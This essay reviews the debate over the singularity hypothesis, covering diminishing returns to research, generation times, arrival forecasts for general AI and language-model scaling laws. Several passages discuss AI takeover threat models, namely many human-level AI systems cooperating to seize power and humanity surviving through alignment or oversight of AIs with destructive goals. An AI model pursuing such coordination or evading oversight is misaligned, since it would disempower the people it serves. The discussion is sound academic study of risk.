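Ideas get harder to find in every row, including the one where progress accelerates, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Even where growth fades, AI labour greatly speeds up progress. With the chess figures, a thousandfold gain would take 21 years with AI labour, compared with more than 3,000 years with a constant human workforce.

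The formula is an imperfect model of Good's idea. Ord points out that it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. So it could be an underestimate, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. On the other hand, it treats labour as the only input to research, when researchers also need compute for experiments.

### The dispute over diminishing returns

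Thorstad discussed this problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2024, after *Summary* (Harris, 2024) presented the paper there. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, objected that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns to research, provided that AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that the paper does not treat diminishing returns as decisive, since advocates of an intelligence explosion can always "strengthen [their] growth assumptions proportionally". He said that diminishing returns are one of five reasons for doubt, and that advocates still need a strong argument to overcome all five.

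That describes the paper accurately, but Thorstad had made a stronger claim on a blog, writing that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow", even if AI does all the research. A commenter on an earlier *Summary* by Nicholas Kruus pointed out that this doesn't follow, because the research effort may grow faster than the difficulty. The computer vision row in the table is an example.

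Sevilla and Thorstad also disagreed about how surprising an explosion would be. Sevilla said that accelerating growth had been normal for most of human history. Thorstad called this "deeply misleading" because the fastest sustained growth on record is exponential, and although economies had moved from slower to faster rates, growth at each stage had not been accelerating. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, replied that a series of moves to faster growth sounds very much like acceleration. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer that supports Sevilla. Kremer found that over the past million years the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size, a pattern that produces hyperbolic growth. An explosion looks extraordinary compared with the steady growth of modern economies, but less so compared with Kremer's million-year record. Historical acceleration is still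 weak evidence about AI, since it depended on a growing human population.

One participant in the same discussion also complained that Thorstad never says what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would be enough. Under the growth law, a reliable estimate of r well above 1 for AI research as a whole would be strong evidence for acceleration. Nobody has such an estimate, since many of the existing ones have ranges that span 1.

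Even a precise estimate of r would not settle how far the acceleration would go. Ord shows that runaway growth depends on returns at every level of capability, so measurements over a limited range can't prove it or rule it out. Thorstad made the same point against Chalmers's use of Turing, but it applies equally to critics of the intelligence explosion. An r of 0.8 today could rise after a later change in method, and an r of 1.5 could fall as AI approached the limits of what software can do.

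### The time each cycle takes

When r is above 1, the formula makes A infinite after a finite time, which is about five and a half years in the computer vision example. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The formula may describe the early part of an explosion well and then fail when progress reaches some limit. Ord's main result concerns one such limit, the time each round of improvement takes.

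The growth law treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in efficiency immediately sped up the search for the next. In practice AI improves in steps. A developer builds a model, the model helps to design its successor, and only after the developer has built the successor does the next round begin. Ord calls the time for one round the *generation time*. Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

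- The generation times, added together, come to a finite total.
- The gains, added together, grow without limit.

If the rounds take a year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. Capability would then become infinite in that time even if each gain were small, so long as the total of the gains has no upper limit. But if no round can take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite no matter how large the gains are. The rounds must also shorten quickly enough. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have finished.

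*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, likewise notes that larger gains in one generation need not shorten the next generation, and that checking each improvement may come to require more resources. The AI Futures Model's allowance for retraining time reflects the same concern.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can approach zero. Some rounds of improvement take seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software tools around it. Others take months, such as designing a better pre-training run, or decades, such as replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. The quick rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve too.

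A minimum generation time rules out infinite speed, but it may make little practical difference. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems designing their own computer chips. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five are unaffected and take 46.5 months in total. The next five take a month each, so ten doublings, which give a roughly thousandfold gain, take 51.5 months instead of just under 48.

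Ord therefore distinguishes growth that reaches infinity in finite time from growth that is merely faster than exponential, as does *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025). Economists' usual formula doesn't capture this difference, because in it all faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time. If growth in some measure of AI capability rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, many readers of that literature would infer that the measure was on course to do so, but the same pattern could continue forever without the measure ever becoming infinite.

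Ord finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI takes over research and generation times fall. Once generation times can fall no further, growth would settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off as AI nears some ceiling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also expects an S-shaped curve, because friction usually slows growth in finite systems long before it could become infinite. It cites Thorstad for the view that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. The height of the ceiling matters more than its existence. Thorstad's examples from chip-making show that limits exist, but not that AI would meet them before it far surpassed humans.

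### A weaker hypothesis

In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought researcher Tom Davidson reply to Thorstad and other critics by separating a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. Both predict a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, but the strong version also makes the demanding assumptions about growth that Thorstad attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the weak version has much better support, faces weaker objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable" but takes seriously the idea that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

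Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model of the feedback between AI and AI research. By default, they assume that doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers, and that these are as useful as the same number of human ones. A reader of the draft objected that copies of one AI would share the same blind spots, whereas a new human colleague brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented engineer at a leading AI company would bring no new background but could retrain and pursue different ideas, while a company that kept hiring would have to accept less and less talented people.

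Much depends on this assumption. If useful AI labour grew only as the square root of efficiency, because each extra copy added less than the last, growth would accelerate only if r were above 2. The only estimate for AI software that high is a simple calculation for chess.

The choice of method matters just as much. Kirk-Giannini preferred the simpler of two sets of figures from Erdil and colleagues, arguing that a simple calculation is less exposed to a bad choice of model. This raises the estimate of r for linear programming from about 1.1 to 1.7 and changes the forecast for chess from fading growth to an explosion. The strong version therefore now has more support than Chalmers's remark about Turing, but it still depends on choices that the data can't settle.

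In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast episode recorded in October 2025, Haimes asked Thorstad how believers in a singularity respond to the paper. Thorstad, who did not name Kirk-Giannini or Davidson, said that some now defend a weak hypothesis that AI will improve, but not necessarily at an accelerating rate or to a level orders of magnitude beyond humans. He said people are free to make this claim, but that it is "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion". In his view, everybody had agreed until very recently that the singularity hypothesis involved accelerating growth and a break in history, and the word "weak" was a way to back out of that. He acknowledged that some critics had produced mathematical models of their own, but said that redefinition was a more common response.

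This is only partly right as history. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists "singularity" among the few terms in the field that later writers kept using, but they did not always use it in the same way. Chalmers did set the threshold very high, at machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. However, in 2010 he also described several senses of "singularity" and chose one that requires neither infinite intelligence nor ever-faster computers. Thorstad also accepts prolonged exponential growth as one form of the hypothesis.

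Thorstad has a point, because evidence for the weak version does not automatically support conclusions based on the strong one. Harris made a similar point in the forum discussion. AI that could do most human jobs might greatly speed up economic growth, but showing that it could overpower humanity would take a further argument. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, suggested an intermediate hypothesis that the economy would grow more than tenfold within a decade.

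The weak version would be important even without acceleration. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast but never speeds it up further. A decade's worth of progress would arrive every year, leaving much less time for safety research and for society to adapt. Thorstad's doubts about growth that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude don't apply to this case, but the objection about bottlenecks does. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, even infinitely fast AI could not speed up the whole by more than a factor of ten.

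## Whether that argument also counts against the arrival of general AI

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will far surpass humans. Two advocates of an intelligence explosion whom he cites set the minimum for this at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, whereas general AI only has to match people. A critic who uses Thorstad's reasons against the premise that general AI will arrive must therefore show that they still hold for a much smaller gain in ability.

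### What Thorstad grants

Thorstad calls doubts about human-level AI "well taken" but does not rely on them. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. He does this because many AI researchers expect human-level AI this century, which makes denying it controversial, while he thinks rejecting the singularity hypothesis should not be controversial. If his argument works, it works even against people who are sure that general AI is coming, but he offers no case against its arrival.

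A few passages come close to challenging the ten-year claim directly. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect the regular doubling of transistors on a chip to end this decade. In a footnote, he discusses scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. He says that even most researchers who study these laws doubt that current growth will continue. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini go further in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. They read Thorstad, together with the earlier critics Modis and Plebe and Perconti, as arguing that the rapid growth in AI capabilities will level off "in the near future". That argument would directly challenge the ten-year claim, but Thorstad gives no date for the slowdown and no level of ability at which it would begin. His concession about research that goes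 only a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge also counts against that reading.

In October 2025 Haimes asked Thorstad about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Thorstad said that its writers were serious people who could have done better, and that on a close look the arguments "really weren't there". This criticises the evidence for a very early arrival, but it isn't evidence for a late one. When Haimes asked whether the AI boom was about to end, Thorstad declined to forecast, and said that anyone who really knew would be trading on Wall Street. He added that sceptics had embarrassed themselves too, by saying that AI would never do something that it then did six months later.

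A full published version of the argument against arrival is hard to find. It would have to run roughly as follows:

1. General AI is a certain distance beyond present AI.
2. Each further step towards it takes more research, compute or money than the last.
3. Developers will not be able to increase these inputs fast enough to keep up the pace.
4. At the slower pace that results, AI will not cover the distance by the stated date.

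Thorstad's evidence mainly supports the second premise. The fourth depends on how large the distance is, which is harder to establish when arguing against the arrival of general AI than when arguing against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad did not have to measure the distance, because the singularity hypothesis itself says that machines will surpass us by orders of magnitude, but nobody has stipulated how far present AI is from the human level.

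### The five reasons with a nearer target

Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence mostly doesn't apply to the arrival of general AI, because it rests on how rare sustained accelerating growth is. General AI could arrive through steady or even slowing growth. Thorstad himself cites two surveys in which the median AI researcher gave an even chance of human-level AI by about the middle of the century. The superforecasters of 2022 were far more doubtful, but the 13% chance they gave AGI by 2070 is still higher than people usually give an extraordinary claim. The demand keeps some force against forecasts that general AI will arrive in the next two or three years, because that window is narrow.

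The growing difficulty of finding ideas still matters, but it compounds, so its effect depends on how many improvements are needed. If each improvement takes 5% more research than the one before, the tenth takes about one and a half times as much as the first, and the hundredth takes about 125 times as much. An intelligence explosion might involve a hundred such improvements, while general AI might need ten or might also need a hundred.

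Bottlenecks are a weaker objection to the arrival of general AI than to an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires everything to speed up at once, and Thorstad finds it implausible that mining, factory construction and power generation could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. But AI has been improving quickly despite these delays. The years it takes to build a chip factory prevent a sudden acceleration without slowing progress below its present pace. A bottleneck would delay general AI only if it tightened, for example because developers ran short of something that used to be plentiful.

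Human-level intelligence is physically possible, since human brains have it. As Bales and colleagues recount, Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce such intelligence, nothing in principle stops people from producing it artificially. But the limits on chip-making that Thorstad lists could slow the growth of compute before anyone has built general AI by current methods. Thorstad accepts that engineers may sometimes get round such limits, but expects growth to slow while they look for a way.

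The remaining claim is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI stands at 80% of the human level on some agreed scale, and that each doubling of compute adds one percentage point. AI would then match humans after 20 doublings, but would need another 99,900 to become a thousand times as intelligent. Returns low enough to rule out an intelligence explosion could therefore still allow general AI, though it would be expensive.

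Two of Thorstad's own examples, chess and Go, support this. Programs for both games improved only linearly, yet they went on to beat the best human players. Poor returns to compute delayed this result but did not prevent it, because linear improvement was enough to reach the human level. The shape of the curve does not show whether the same is true of all cognitive work.

So three of the five reasons (harder ideas, physical limits and poor returns to hardware) can still count against the arrival of general AI, and a fourth can if some bottleneck tightens. How strongly they count depends on how much more progress general AI requires.

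### The remaining distance

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that effective compute doubles over the next six months and that each later doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The table gives the total time for ten, twenty and forty doublings, or roughly a thousandfold, a millionfold and a trillionfold increase. The other rows cover a milder slowdown and no slowdown.

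| Extra time for each successive doubling | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Forty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 6 years | 17 years | 60 years |
| 10% | 8 years | 29 years | 220 years |
| 20% | 13 years | 93 years | 3,700 years |

The 20% slowdown adds eight years over ten doublings and more than 3,500 years over forty. Someone who knew the exact rate of slowdown but not how many doublings remained before general AI could not say whether it would arrive in the 2030s or after the year 5000.

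With a 20% slowdown, eight doublings fit into the next ten years and eighteen fit before 2100. If general AI is at most eight doublings away, the ten-year claim still holds. If it is nine to eighteen away, general AI arrives too late for the ten-year claim but still comes this century. The slowdown refutes the possibility claim as well only if general AI is more than eighteen doublings away.

The example favors the critic by starting from a slower pace than the recent one. At the recent pace of 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute doubles about every three and a half months, and starting from there would cut every figure in the table by about two-fifths. The 20% is also an assumption. To justify it, a critic has to explain why AI developers won't be able to keep up the pace by spending more, as chip-makers did for four decades.

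Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI show how uncertain the distance is. From Cotra's starting point for 2025, the estimate based on a human lifetime is about five doublings away, which would take about three years at the pace of the example with a 20% slowdown. On the same assumptions, the estimates based on neural networks are between 18 and 35 doublings away, or 60 to 1,400 years, and the one based on evolution is 48 doublings away, or about 15,000 years.

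Those distances assume the algorithms of 2020, so they are too long. If better algorithms have tripled the productivity of compute each year, the rate Astral Codex Ten reported, five years of progress equal about eight doublings of compute. The lowest of the neural network estimates would then be ten doublings away, or 13 years at the example's pace. Compute would already have passed the human-lifetime estimate, which suggests that the estimate was too low, since nobody has yet built general AI.

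Dung tried to judge the distance by performance instead. In 2024, Dung compared OpenAI's language models and thought that the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4 looked much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and human-level reasoning. This is a reasonable impression, but it does not tell us how long the rest will take, which depends on how much research and compute it requires. If each gain in performance takes more compute than the last, closing a small remaining gap could take more compute than all the progress before it.

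Converting effective compute into general ability is hard even in principle. Bales and colleagues point out that we may be able to rank systems by intelligence without being able to say how many times more intelligent one is than another. They raise this against Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which makes sense only if one level of intelligence can be a multiple of another. It is equally a problem for claims that AI is "nearly" at the human level or "nowhere near" it. Effective compute avoids the problem by measuring what goes into AI, but nobody has a formula for converting it into general ability.

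Forecasters have changed their estimates of when the remaining work will be finished. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts to earlier dates only three months after publishing the model that produced them. The revision may well be sensible, but the forecasts would not change so fast if people knew well how much work remained.

### Whether many human-level systems would be enough

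Defenders of the case for catastrophe can argue that less advanced AI would be enough. Dung's first premise requires neither an intelligence explosion nor *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at practically every mental task. Bales and colleagues likewise distinguish "supercapability" from "supernumerosity". Software is easy to copy, so the number of capable AI systems could grow quickly, and if they cooperated, their numbers alone might let them take a good deal of power. People might also give them power because they are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

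*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes a scenario in which millions of AI systems, each about as able as a human, control weapons systems and large parts of the economy. In this scenario, competition between these systems and humans could destroy humanity even though no single system is a genius.

This is a good answer to someone who infers that AI is safe because there will be no intelligence explosion. It is a much weaker answer to a slowdown objection, because somebody still has to build the human-level systems. The number of systems helps answer that objection only if systems that fall short of general AI could be dangerous together. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes how different systems, each better than humans in different areas, might cooperate to seize power that none of them could seize alone. If that is enough, AI needs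 less progress to become dangerous. In the worked example, needing ten doublings instead of twenty shortens the wait by 80 years. But every copy needs compute to run, so a shortage of compute would limit the number of systems as well as their ability.

Bales makes the whole scenario conditional on cooperation, which is its weak point. According to Bales, cooperation depends on whether AI systems can do the reasoning it requires, whether humans have anything to offer them, and whether AI systems have better ways to cooperate with each other than with people. Dung, in a later commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, describes a world with many superhuman systems that coordinate badly. None of them could take over, because the others might stop it, and in the best case humanity would be about as safe as if AI had never become so powerful. Similarly, Dung suggests, no human has caused an existential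 catastrophe so far because one person lacks the ability and large groups find it hard to organise for that purpose. Having more AI systems can therefore make us safer as well as less safe.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: AI systems might control what people do, take away their ability to build good lives, or remove humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. Bales also doubts that modest systems could cause the most radical kinds, because these would require AI to gain an extremely large amount of power. Bales calls the case for expecting AI to gain that much power speculative. AI might speed up its own progress by helping to build better AI and by generating profits that pay for more research, but Bales concedes that diminishing returns could undermine both processes.

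### A plateau as a way to survive

Cappelen and colleagues give the slowdown objection a definite place in the wider argument. They start from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways, which they call *survival stories*:

- **Technical plateau**: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
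- **Cultural plateau**: humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful.
- **Alignment**: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight**: people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have the goal of destroying us.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of those chances is 50%, the risk is 6.25%.

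How much a technical plateau matters in this calculation depends on the other three stories. One of their imaginary readers puts the most faith in alignment, gives a technical plateau a 10% chance and ends up with a 21.6% risk of destruction. If strong evidence of diminishing returns persuaded this reader to raise the 10% to 50% and change nothing else, the risk would fall to 12%, which is much lower but hardly low enough to ignore.

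Cappelen and colleagues raise three difficulties for the technical plateau. First, AI might improve itself until it was superintelligent. Second, large numbers of human-level systems might be dangerous without superintelligence. Third, they see good evidence that general AI is on its way, because scaling laws have predicted many of the gains in language models and models have gained new abilities with more compute. They then consider two replies. One is that planning cannot come from scaling alone, so general AI will need a new architecture. The other is that there is too little human text, and models learn badly from text written by other models. They answer that these problems may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia.

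That answer is a weaker rebuttal than it seems, because Cappelen and colleagues are asking whether humanity will survive the next few thousand years, and someone may well find a new architecture or a new source of data in that time. The arrival premise concerns 2100, or the next ten years, so a problem that matters "for decades" is what the critic needs. In the worked example, twenty doublings take 93 years with a 20% slowdown, so general AI would miss Dung's deadline but still arrive near the start of the period Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. They say their challenges could also apply to shorter periods, but this one gets weaker as the period shrinks.

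A slowdown may be valuable even if it only delays general AI. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, discuss how to bring about a ban on advanced AI research and note that even a temporary ban could help by giving researchers more time to work on safety. A slowdown of several decades would give them similar time without anyone having to enforce it.

It is not always clear whether a halt in progress would count as technical. Cappelen and colleagues observe that science depends on investment, talent and suitable norms as well as on the facts about algorithms. If progress stopped because investors had lost interest, one could call the plateau technical or cultural. The label does not matter for their purposes, since humanity survives either way. It matters more to a forecast, because a plateau caused by lost investment could end if investors returned, unlike one caused by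 physical limits.

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published four commentaries on the paper, and none argues at length about how likely a technical plateau is. Sterri and Skjelbred write about the ban. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc contests only what the paper says about alignment and directs every objection at the second premise. Dung writes about the method of estimating the risk.

Vredenburgh comes closest to the subject by asking whether a technical plateau would save us. Drawing on work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Vredenburgh contrasts decisive risks, such as a nuclear war that someone starts on purpose, with risks that build up gradually, as in the 2008 financial crisis. No bank set out to wreck the world economy, but years of deregulation had let banks reduce their reserves, and the system looked sound until a shock came that it could no longer absorb. Widespread use of fairly weak AI in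 government, business and the armed forces might weaken society in the same way. Even if progress in AI stopped, the danger would keep growing as people put existing systems to more uses.

Cappelen and colleagues replied in December 2025 that their definition already covers this case. If weak AI drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, it would have been powerful enough to do so, so there would have been no technical plateau in their sense. This reply preserves the claim that a technical plateau means survival, but makes the plateau much harder to reach, because progress would have to stop at a level where AI could not destroy us by any route, however slow. Diminishing returns are no reason to expect it to stop that early, and if Vredenburgh is right about the risk from weak systems, AI may have passed that level already.

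### Where the burden of proof lies

These writers disagree about who bears the burden of proof, partly because they are discussing different claims. Thorstad places it on advocates of an intelligence explosion, because the kind of growth they predict is so rare. In the interview with Haimes, he also asked for evidence from anyone who thinks that "radically super intelligent AI is right on the horizon", and said that he often does not see adequate grounds for that belief. That belief is still about superintelligence, and if the demand for evidence rests on how unusual the predicted growth is, it does not automatically apply to a forecast of general AI that involves no unusual growth.

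People who dismiss the risk usually criticise stories of destruction as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues shift the burden to these critics by listing survival stories, which are meant to make them say how humanity will survive. A critic who expects a technical plateau is then relying on a speculative story too. Svarc objects that, in the case of alignment, Cappelen and colleagues seem to assume a "default path" to destruction that somebody has to block. Svarc argues that raising a difficulty for a survival story does not show that the story is improbable. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they only meant to lower its probability somewhat.

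Dung denies that either side can treat its view as the default. According to Dung, an argument for catastrophe gives a lower bound on the risk, because it leaves out other ways things could go wrong, while a list of survival stories gives an upper bound, because it leaves out other ways we might survive. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. Evidence of a slowdown lowers both bounds, because it makes Dung's first premise less likely and a technical plateau more likely.

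Dung's position on the arrival of general AI seems the most reasonable. Bales and colleagues found neither side of the singularity debate fully convincing, and Bales agrees with other philosophers that we do not understand general intelligence well enough to be confident about whether or when machines will have it. That uncertainty does not support a sceptic's very low probability. Thorstad's refusal to forecast is consistent, but anyone who takes that position can't also say that general AI is unlikely this century.

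How much evidence a critic needs depends on the conclusion they want to draw. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that someone who gives the two kinds of plateau a combined chance of 80% must still give alignment or oversight a 75% chance of success to keep the risk of destruction down to 5%. Someone who relied on a plateau alone would have to be 95% sure of it, and sure that it would last for thousands of years. Evidence that research productivity is falling falls far short of justifying that confidence. Casting serious doubt on the ten-year claim takes much less evidence, because a modest slowdown is enough if general AI is more than about eight doublings away.

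## How much improvement extra computing power buys

Developers have relied heavily on extra compute to improve language models. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the compute used to how well a model predicts the next word. According to these formulas, each further improvement requires multiplying the compute again. Critics conclude that progress will soon cost too much to sustain. This doesn't necessarily follow, because next-word prediction is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

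### Loss and the first scaling laws

During pre-training, a model works through text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* on a token is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3, 50% gives about 0.7, and 100% gives zero. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text that the model hasn't trained on.

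Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the average falls as models grow. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Provided there was enough data and the model was the best size for the budget, the results fitted a simple formula across eight orders of magnitude of compute:

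loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.050

This is a *power law*, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the compute lowers it by 11%, however much compute the developer starts with.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their scaling laws imply diminishing returns. They also wrote that the trend had to level off eventually, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at large scales, and they used the point where this happened to guess that the trend would level off at or before a loss of about 1.7 and roughly 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten.

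### A formula with a floor

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the levelling-off into the formula. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The middle term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the last term shrinks as it trains on more text. The 1.69 is the *irreducible loss*, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. (Someone who understands coin tosses perfectly still has a loss of 0.69 when predicting them.)

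Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on size. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow equally, which for the same increase means a little over three times each. They tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's advice was wrong partly because the experiments used small models and left some parameters out of the count.

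If the developer splits compute optimally, the avoidable part of the loss (everything above 1.69) falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. The table shows the resulting predictions.

| Training compute (operations) | Total loss | Avoidable loss | Fall in total loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 0.91 | – |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 0.45 | 18% |
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 10^26 | 1.80 | 0.11 | 6% |
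| 10^28 | 1.74 | 0.05 | 3% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the avoidable loss. But each increase reduces total loss by less than the one before, because a growing share of the remaining loss is irreducible.

### Whether the laws still hold

The exact numbers in the table are not very reliable, since the lower rows go far beyond the experiments. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work from partly reconstructed data, challenged Hoffmann and colleagues' confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues had also noticed that very small models led to different projections from larger ones.

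Developers have also stopped treating the Chinchilla recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter as a rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users also has to pay to run the model, so it may prefer to train a smaller one on far more text than the recipe recommends.

The law's general shape has held up better. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, fitted a law with a floor on loss to a series of small training runs, then trained a model with eight times the compute of the largest run. Its loss was lower than predicted, by no more than 0.03. This final run still used only about 1/8,000 of the 10^25 operations that they give as the budget of a modern pre-training run.

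### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord argues that people have misread these laws as good news. The exponent in Kaplan's formula is 0.05, or one-twentieth, so halving the loss requires doubling compute twenty times, which multiplies it by just over a million (2^20). Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required rises as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but that power is rarely above three.

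Ord thinks the usual graphs hide how quickly the compute needed for better accuracy grows. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along the compute axis multiplies compute by a fixed factor, and a power law appears as a reassuring straight line. Kaplan's graph also stretches the loss axis, which covers only about half an order of magnitude, until the line runs from corner to corner, so readers can learn nothing from its slope on the page. When Ord redraws the graph with ordinary axes, the required compute rises steeply as accuracy improves.

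OpenAI's GPT-3 was noticeably better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was noticeably better than GPT-3, but each new model took about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. Ord comments that in any other part of life we would expect some improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take the need for such increases as evidence that an approach was failing.

Ord thinks better algorithms don't solve the problem. They cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, but they lower only the constant in the formula, not the exponent. If reaching a certain loss takes 900 units of compute this year, it may take 300 next year, but halving that loss will still take a million times as much compute.

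This seems mostly right about the past decade, but not as a general rule. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent, but later improvements to transformers hardly did. Chen and colleagues report a newer exception. They begin training with a shallower network, then copy some of its layers partway through to make it deeper. At 10^20 operations this method needs 1.6 times less compute than a standard transformer, and they project that the advantage will grow to 2.7 times at 10^25. If so, an improvement that requires a hundredfold increase in compute with a standard transformer would require about an eightyfold increase with the new design, which would hardly change Ord's conclusion.

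Exponents may depend mainly on the training text, which would explain why they are so hard to change with better model designs. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted how fast loss falls with more data from two properties of the text alone: how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how much easier the next token becomes to guess with more context. Their predictions matched experiments with two families of models. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that the exponents shifted steadily as they trained models on simpler and simpler versions of natural language.

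### Chess, weather and oil wells

Ord's argument is about language models, but the pattern predates them. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) used historical records to compare performance with computing power in five uses of computers. In each case, a tenfold increase in computing power came with a roughly constant gain in performance.

| Task | Gain with ten times the computing power | Data points | Share of variation that computing power explains |
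|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 22 | 94% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 5 | 87% |
| Finding oil offshore (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

This study is the main evidence for Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Its evidence is strong for chess and weather but thin for proteins, where almost no research group had published how much computing power it used. The oil result comes from a single company, because the data for three others was too sparse or unreliable, and it doesn't account for drilling getting harder each year as companies use up the easy sites.

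Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress in many fields will probably slow if chips stop getting cheaper. Users could afford exponentially more computing power while chips were rapidly getting cheaper, but without those price declines, costs will rise exponentially along with computing power.

### Halving the loss near its floor

All of these results show poor returns on the measure the researchers chose, and total loss is a particularly misleading measure. Ord's factor of a million comes from Kaplan's formula, which has no floor. At around 10^20 operations, a tenfold increase in compute lowers total loss by about 10% under both Kaplan's formula and Hoffmann's. But Hoffmann's formula has a floor above 1.30, so under it no amount of compute could halve the loss of 2.60 in the table's first row.

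The part of the loss that never goes away comes from the text, so it is no reason for pessimism about AI. Kaplan and colleagues illustrated this by imagining a string of random tokens added to every passage. Every model's loss would rise by the same amount, and improvements would look smaller in percentage terms, but the models would be just as capable. They suggested that the distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it might greatly improve quality.

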